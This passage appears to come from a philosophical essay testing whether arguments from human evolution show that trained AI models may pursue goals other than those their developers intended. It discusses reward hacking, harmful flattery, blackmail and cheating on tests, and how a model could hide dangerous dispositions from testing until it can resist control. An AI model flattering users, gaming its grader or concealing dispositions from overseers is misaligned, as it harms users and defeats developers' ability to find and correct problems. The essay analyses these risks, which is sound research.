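*Human Values Are Contingent* makes a similar guess about empathy. Early humans could predict one another by using their own brains as a model, which may be why we still wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe. A network has no body and doesn't start with anything like a human brain, so it has to learn to predict people in some other way.

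Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, draw the opposite lesson from the size of the genome. Since selection acts only on genes, they compare it to training a program that then trains a network. The network's quirks would be hard to predict from the outer program's objective, but they argue that we can learn little from this about training a network directly. They add that a child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too, and conclude, "You do get what you train for."

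A larger store of information lets training fit both the behaviour that developers want and an imitation of a good motive more closely, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Children are good evidence that direct learning can pass on values, but they already have human brains, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that another species would respond differently to the same upbringing.

Their reply also weakens the comparison with contraception. If our strong, simple desires came from squeezing instructions for a brain into a small genome, we have less reason to expect gradient descent to produce similar desires. They partly accept this. Llama has 126 layers with about four successive steps in each, so it can take only about 500 successive steps before producing each word or part of a word. Their "wild guess" is that models like this were mostly large collections of shallow patterns. They expect more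 capable systems to develop messy goals from such patterns, but we can't learn from human evolution whether that will happen.

### Selected for one thing, aiming at another

The first biological conclusion is that the criterion of selection need not be the agent's end. Two animals that behave alike leave the same number of offspring on average, whatever their motives, so selection can favour a behaviour without favouring any particular motive for it.

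Like evolution, training selects on behaviour whenever it scores what a model does. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a chatbot's training data fits both doing what really helps people and doing what makes them say it helped. Scoring the model's written reasoning doesn't remove this ambiguity, because writing is also behaviour. The conclusion that an agent's goals can differ from the criterion that produced it therefore carries over to trained networks. Even critics who think the evolutionary argument is hopeless tend to accept that goals and criterion can differ.

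But this conclusion means only that we can't infer a network's goal from its training criterion, not that the two differ. The late checkpoint of o3 kept or broke its promises according to what it believed the grader rewarded, which is some evidence that they can be close. Barnett and colleagues compare the case to a colleague who brings homemade biscuits to the office. The biscuits could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe this without specific evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its motives, because developers trained it until it sounded friendly. The colleague's case is different because we can guess their motives from knowing other people. Still, if we know so little about which motives are common in networks, we also can't be confident that a given network has alien ones.

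Whether the conclusion carries over depends partly on what we mean by a goal. On Butlin's theory, a network trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks has the goal of getting more reward, even if it never represents reward. If so, the training criterion is an end of the network, and the conclusion holds only for proximate ends, the things that the network itself pursues when it acts.

### Wanting the means for its own sake

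Squirrels hide nuts in autumn, which helped their ancestors survive the winter. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a squirrel plausibly doesn't know that hiding nuts will give it food later, and that it hides them because it wants to. A squirrel planning for winter might choose places that were easier to remember. They report that the few studies of the subject suggest squirrels fail to recover over 70 per cent of their nuts.

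In this example, the animal may want for its own sake something that selection favored only as a means to reproduction. The biological basis for this second conclusion is that animals can inherit a desire without any belief about why it is useful.

Training can produce something similar. If a model is rewarded for writing correct programs, training may strengthen its tendency to run tests before finishing, and the model may still run them for a user who only wants a rough sketch. Yudkowsky and Soares think that chatbots have acquired something like a basic drive to flatter, because training often rewarded flattery, and that this drive continues even when flattery harms a user at risk of psychosis.

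Whether flattery is then a terminal end depends on the theory of desire. If desires are states that guide flexible action, a network can have terminal desires for things that training favoured as means, though a devaluation test might show that a particular case is only a habit. On Schroeder's theory, a desire must drive reward-based learning, and there is little evidence that released models have an internal reward of the right kind. If that theory is right, we should say only that the disposition outlasts its usefulness, a more modest conclusion that carries over to networks on any of the theories.

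It is harder to predict which means a network will come to want. Yudkowsky and Soares list blackmail, cheating on programming tasks and extreme flattery among the signs that AI systems have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues object that people do all of these things. This is roughly what we should expect from models that learn from human writing, and it suggests that a network's ends may depend heavily on pretraining as well as reward. The resemblance to people isn't entirely reassuring, because a very powerful system with ordinary human selfishness could also be dangerous.

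### The missing concept of fitness

One explanation for why proximate ends are crude is that the agent can't represent the ultimate one. A squirrel can't want to spread its genes, because it has no idea what genes are. Our ancestors couldn't want inclusive fitness either, since nobody had the concept until the twentieth century. They also had to eat before they could understand nutrition. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it was much easier for genes to connect the taste of sugar to an existing reward system than to build in a concept of nutrition and the knowledge of which foods are nutritious.

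A language model, by contrast, has usually been trained on text about reward, honesty and human welfare by the time reinforcement learning begins, and it can describe what its developers want. Reinforcement learning can then strengthen computations that use these concepts. A model can learn, for example, to recognise that a distressed user has an irrational belief and to question it gently. Some critics add that no genome could have specified a desire for something as abstract as fitness, whatever culture a child grew up in. If so, selection's failure to produce this desire is very weak evidence about whether gradient descent could produce a desire for what developers intend.

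The usual reply is that a system can represent an aim without adopting it. People who learn about inclusive fitness, for example, still like ice cream. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that learning from human text makes an AI system more likely to care about human ideas, but say that this "doesn't help much". They think a few human concepts might get mixed into the system's drives, but that caring about people in exactly the right way is a narrow target. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they also guess that a system won't pick up preferences from whatever concepts its training text happens to mention.

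The reply is correct, but ice cream is a poor test of it. People learned about fitness only after selection had shaped their tastes, whereas a model has the relevant concepts during its training.

The desire for grandchildren is a better test, because our ancestors presumably knew what grandchildren were, and wanting as many as possible would have tracked fitness much more closely than a taste for sugar does. Yet this didn't become most people's overriding desire. One possible reason is that working out how each daily decision would affect the number of one's grandchildren took too much time or intelligence. A capable AI system might not have this problem. Another possible reason is that genes have no easy way to attach a desire to a concept that each brain has to learn for itself. Gradient descent can do this more easily, because it adjusts the parameters that contain the concept.

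The third conclusion therefore fails for language models, though it applies to the CoinRun agent, which saw only pixels and couldn't have represented its reward. A language model may still have crude ends, perhaps because a simple habit earned as much reward as a better motive, or because the raters rewarded the wrong answers. But we can't explain these ends by saying that the model had no concept of anything better. A model that can represent what its developers intend can also represent reward, so having more concepts may also make reward-seeking more likely.

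### When the environment changes

A desire can stay the same while its usual effects disappear. Before reliable contraception, sex often led to children. In his early essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines agents who care only about inclusive fitness. They wouldn't bother having sex with birth control, and they would stop eating sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances of reproducing. Real people still want sex and sweets in those cases.

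Some critics deny that human reproductive drives are a failure of selection. They point out that selection favours passing on inherited traits, which isn't the same as copying DNA molecules. An animal could probably fill its cells with extra copies of its genome without much difficulty, but this wouldn't give it more offspring, and human red blood cells get rid of their DNA. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, which is fairly close to what selection favoured. A stronger drive to reproduce might also have left people with less time to maintain communities and invent things, and industry has since allowed the population to grow to over eight billion.

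The point about industry is the most speculative of these. Selection favours traits that spread faster than their alternatives, and population growth doesn't show that any particular desire does so. Many people have fewer children than they could raise, but far more than they would if they didn't care about sex or children. Whether we call this a success or a failure is partly a matter of interpretation.

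Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* that people have "stayed loyal" to their evolved desires. Sotala also suggests that contraception brought us closer to the conditions in which we evolved. Farming cultures had developed taboos against practices such as infanticide, and contraception gave people another way to limit family size.

The fourth conclusion, that the levels diverge when the environment changes, still holds despite these objections. It needs only some clear cases, such as sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Loyalty to a desire doesn't prevent such cases. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin because it kept heading for the right-hand side of the game level.

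This conclusion also holds if we compare training to learning within a lifetime. Suppose an engineer had designed the human reward system 100,000 years ago, with pain to prevent injuries and a taste for sugar to encourage eating. She might have predicted that people would still love their children today, but probably not that they would spend evenings playing video games or take drugs to reduce the appetite she gave them. Pope's *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* in effect advises developers not to reward AI systems for bad actions, but one reader objected that this amounts to assuming developers already have the right reward function.

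Training does change how often the ends at different levels differ. Moving the coin in a few game levels largely corrected the CoinRun agent, and developers can deliberately include many unusual situations in training. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) notes that no engineer could pause evolution, check how it was going and introduce clever test cases.

Defenders reply that testing has to catch nearly everything. If a model had 20 dangerous dispositions and tests had a 90 per cent chance of catching each one, independently of the others, they would have only about a 12 per cent chance of catching all 20. Some dispositions might also appear only when the system has much more power than it had in any test. A general who would rebel if he commanded a whole army may behave well while commanding one battalion, and it is hard to test realistically what he would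 do with the army.

Barnett and colleagues answer that AI systems will pass through many intermediate stages, in which they can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. Developers can find and correct problems at each stage, as they did between early language models and GPT-5. This reply is strong if power grows gradually and bad dispositions appear early, but much weaker if a system can recognise that it isn't yet powerful enough to act on them. Human evolution doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because nobody was testing our ancestors.

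### Interests at a higher level

In biology, a trait can benefit genes while harming the animal that carries them. Yudkowsky illustrates an extreme version of this with imagined agents who care only about fitness. A grandmother among them would look after her grandchildren until she became too sick to be a net help, and would then kill herself. The fifth conclusion, that the higher level has interests of its own, depends on genes leaving copies, because an effect on those copies can explain a trait even when the trait harms the animal.

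Nothing in an ordinary training run benefits in this way. The network's circuits leave no copies of themselves, and gradient descent doesn't benefit from a lower loss. So the fifth conclusion doesn't carry over, except perhaps where developers build new models from the parameters of successful ones.

Unlike natural selection, developers have interests, which can conflict with what a model pursues. Yudkowsky and Soares compare developers to natural selection because both favour structures that produce the right behaviour without knowing what they are. But nobody loses anything just because a couple's contraception defeats what selection favoured, whereas users may be worse off if a chatbot pursues flattery instead of accuracy. So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently celebrate the human love of beauty, which evolution produced while favouring something else, and still fear that AI systems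 will depart from what their developers intended.

Whether this is a conflict between two sets of interests again depends on which theory of desire is correct. If released models have no desires, what a model does may conflict with people's interests, but the model has nothing at stake. Theories of function don't settle the question, because a circuit may have the function of lowering the loss without having an interest in doing so, just as a smoke alarm gains nothing by detecting smoke.
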